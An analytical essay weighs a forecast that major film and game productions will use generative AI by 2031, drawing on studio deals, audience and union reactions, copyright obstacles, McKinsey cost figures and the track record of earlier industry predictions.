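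Ubisoft has presented more AI experiments than finished uses. In 2023 it presented Ghostwriter, which drafts short lines for background characters to shout. Writers then choose from the drafts and edit them. In November 2025 it showed *Teammates*, a playable research project in which players give spoken orders to AI companions. That same month, players found an AI-generated picture on a loading screen in the released game *Anno 117: Pax Romana*. Ubisoft said the picture was a placeholder the team had missed, and replaced it.

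### Deals that ended and audiences that objected

In September 2024, Lionsgate signed its first agreement with Runway, which was to train a custom model on the studio's library of more than 20,000 films and shows. A year later, TheWrap reported that the library was too small to support such a model and that the rights to the material were hard to clear. These problems changed what the two companies do together but didn't end the relationship, and Lionsgate bought a stake in Runway in 2026.

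Disney's retreat was more complete. *Hollywood Gets AI-curious*, by the newsletter writer massiveflux, recounts that in December 2025 Disney announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI that would have let people put Disney characters into videos made with the Sora app. TechFeed reports that Disney has since dropped the plan. But most of the deal concerned fan videos, and Disney kept recruiting researchers for AI work on its own films.

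In December 2025, Swen Vincke, the head of the game company Larian Studios, said that it used generative AI to explore ideas early in the development of its next big game, *Divinity*. Many players and artists objected. In January, Vincke said that Larian would stop using generative AI for concept art, to leave no doubt about where the game's art came from. The AI output was temporary material that players would never have seen, and film studios treat that use as one of the safest.

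Film audiences also object to AI. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, noticed an odd animated segment while watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August 2026 and correctly guessed that it used AI. It also reports that Roth was heavily criticized after admitting that some scenes used generative AI. Research by the firm NRG found broader opposition among young people, even though many of them use AI themselves.

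Complaints don't necessarily reduce ticket sales, and *Young Washington* found an audience. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) warns that discomfort could make people less interested in watching, and describes the studios as "slow and restrictive" about AI in production. If viewers mind generated actors and scripts most, studios can avoid much of the anger by using AI elsewhere, an approach consistent with their job advertisements.

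Фильм Про reports that the American film academy barred synthetic performers and AI-written scripts from its awards in 2026, but a film with generated crowds can still compete. The Writers Guild was stricter and ended its long sponsorship of the Urbanworld festival after the festival accepted films made with AI.

Workers have good reason to worry about their jobs. According to Duke University, production jobs in Los Angeles County fell by more than 35 percent between October 2022 and February 2026. Strikes, lower spending by streaming companies and cheaper locations probably explain much more of that decline than AI does. But film crews that have already lost a third of their colleagues may resist any tool meant to do more with fewer people. The crew union IATSE accepts AI as a tool for its members only if they don't lose jobs to it.

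### Savings that remain hard to find

Albert Cheng, who heads AI Studios at Amazon MGM, says in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) that the company can make "five movies" for what it would typically spend on one. That would cut the cost of each film by 80 percent. In the article, he doesn't name a film made at that price.

Leaders interviewed for McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* reported more modest results, with potential gains of 5 to 10 percent in specific uses, mostly from trials before filming starts. A few months earlier, in late 2025, studio executives in McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* had expected efficiency gains of up to 80 or 90 percent in effects and 3D assets. Effects may still gain more than 5 to 10 percent, since that figure comes from experience with simpler work. McKinsey sells advice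 on AI and so has a reason to report high gains, which makes the low figure more believable.

Even a large cut in the cost of effects would reduce a film's total budget by a smaller percentage. If effects make up 30 percent of the budget and their cost falls by 80 percent, the film becomes 24 percent cheaper. One executive told McKinsey that cheaper effects historically haven't made films any cheaper, because studios spent the savings on making better films.

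Computer-generated effects spread through Hollywood while blockbuster budgets rose. Studios could likewise adopt AI to make bigger battles and larger crowds without spending less. The lack of savings is therefore weaker evidence against the 2031 forecast than it seems.

### What better models would and wouldn't change

Five years of technical progress could remove some obstacles almost completely and leave others where they are.

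| What slows adoption | Would better models remove it? | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of control over details | Largely | Makers of production software |
| Doubtful copyright in generated material | Partly | Courts and copyright offices |
| Claims over training data | No | Courts, or companies that agree on licences |
| Clients' restrictions | Partly, if good models run on a studio's own computers | Clients |
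| Performers' consent | No | Performers and unions |
| Audience objections | Only to pictures that look wrong | Audiences |
| Long production schedules | Partly | Studios |

The US Copyright Office objects to copyright claims based on prompts because prompts give users too little control. An artist who could position every figure and object in a generated scene would have a stronger claim to own it, though a court would still have to agree.

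Clients' rules could change quickly because so few companies set them. McKinsey calculates that seven buyers account for 84 percent of US spending on content. If three or four of them accepted AI-generated material in finished shots, most large effects houses would soon have a client that allowed it. A court defeat for an AI company could make the same buyers pull back just as quickly. The buyers are also short of money for new work. McKinsey projects that US spending on original content will fall by 2 percent a year, before any effect of AI.

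The union contracts of game performers, screenwriters and screen actors all expire by the middle of 2030, so their terms can be renegotiated before 2031. The unions could win tighter limits on AI or accept looser ones in return for better pay.

Better images may answer only some of the audience's objections. Runway wrote in May that, with a strong enough story, its technology was often "good enough to become invisible". If so, viewers like Rampe would not notice it in the cinema. Those who dislike AI on principle would still object when they found out it had been used, perhaps more angrily if the studio had kept quiet about it.

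Studios have less time to adopt AI by 2031 than the date suggests, especially for games. A big game often takes five years or more to make, so a team working towards a 2031 release may have already chosen its main tools. It can still give its programmers a better coding assistant halfway through, but changing how it builds characters would be much riskier. The forecast concerns production processes, so a film or game still unfinished in 2031 could count.

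### How much weight the forecast deserves

Animum's respondents know more about how studios work than most people who predict the future of film, and many of them would notice early if a new tool began to spread. They know less about how judges will rule or what a client's lawyers will accept, and either could decide whether big-budget productions use AI by 2031.

The 85 percent is the share of respondents who agreed, not a probability, and it doesn't show how sure any of them were. If all 100 respondents had thought the chance was only 55 percent, all 100 could still have answered yes. Allowing for sampling error, the result implies that between 77 and 91 percent of similar professionals would give the same answer.

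Vague forecasts have been common in this industry. In May 2024, Variety and HarrisX asked 150 US media decision makers how generative AI would affect different jobs within two years. For nearly every job, most expected an impact, which Variety explains meant any change to how people did the work. That had very probably come true by May 2026, since even using a chatbot to write emails would count. The forecast was safe because it required so little, and Animum's forecast is also safe on the weak reading.

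Bolder predictions have been less accurate. In November 2023, DreamWorks co-founder Jeffrey Katzenberg said that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and predicted that within three years it would take less than a tenth of that. Those three years ended last month. Small teams can now make an animated short in weeks, as Contanimation did with *Don Quixote*, but the leaders McKinsey interviewed in the last of those years reported only modest gains, and several thought that AI output often fell short of premium standards.

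In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Bain, cited by Autodesk, game executives predicted that generative AI would support the development of half of all game content in five to ten years, or between 2028 and 2033. It is too early to test that prediction. Only 25 executives took part, and "support" is again vague, since it could arguably cover a whole level if a programmer asked a chatbot about one line of its code.

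Studios may adopt AI slowly, as they did digital effects. McKinsey's interviewees point out that nearly two decades passed between the founding of ILM and *Jurassic Park*, whose digital dinosaurs changed the industry. This comparison exaggerates the likely delay for AI, because ILM began mainly with physical models and cameras, and generative AI needs no new cinemas or special workstations on every desk. Netflix announced its first original series with generated final footage, *El Eternauta*, in July 2025. A year later, it counted about 300 titles that had used generative AI in some way.

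McKinsey expects AI to influence about 20 percent of spending on original content within five years, a more specific forecast than Animum's for almost the same period. Most spending would be unaffected, but most big films could easily include some generated material, since even one generated crowd would count. On the evidence from 2026, this seems more likely than not by 2031. Generated lead performances in most big films seem unlikely, since actors, audiences and awards bodies all resist them.

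In November 2025, the game publisher Square Enix set a target of automating 70 percent of its testing and debugging with generative AI by the end of 2027. Predictions that specify a task, a share and a date, as this target does, are more useful because people can check whether they came true.
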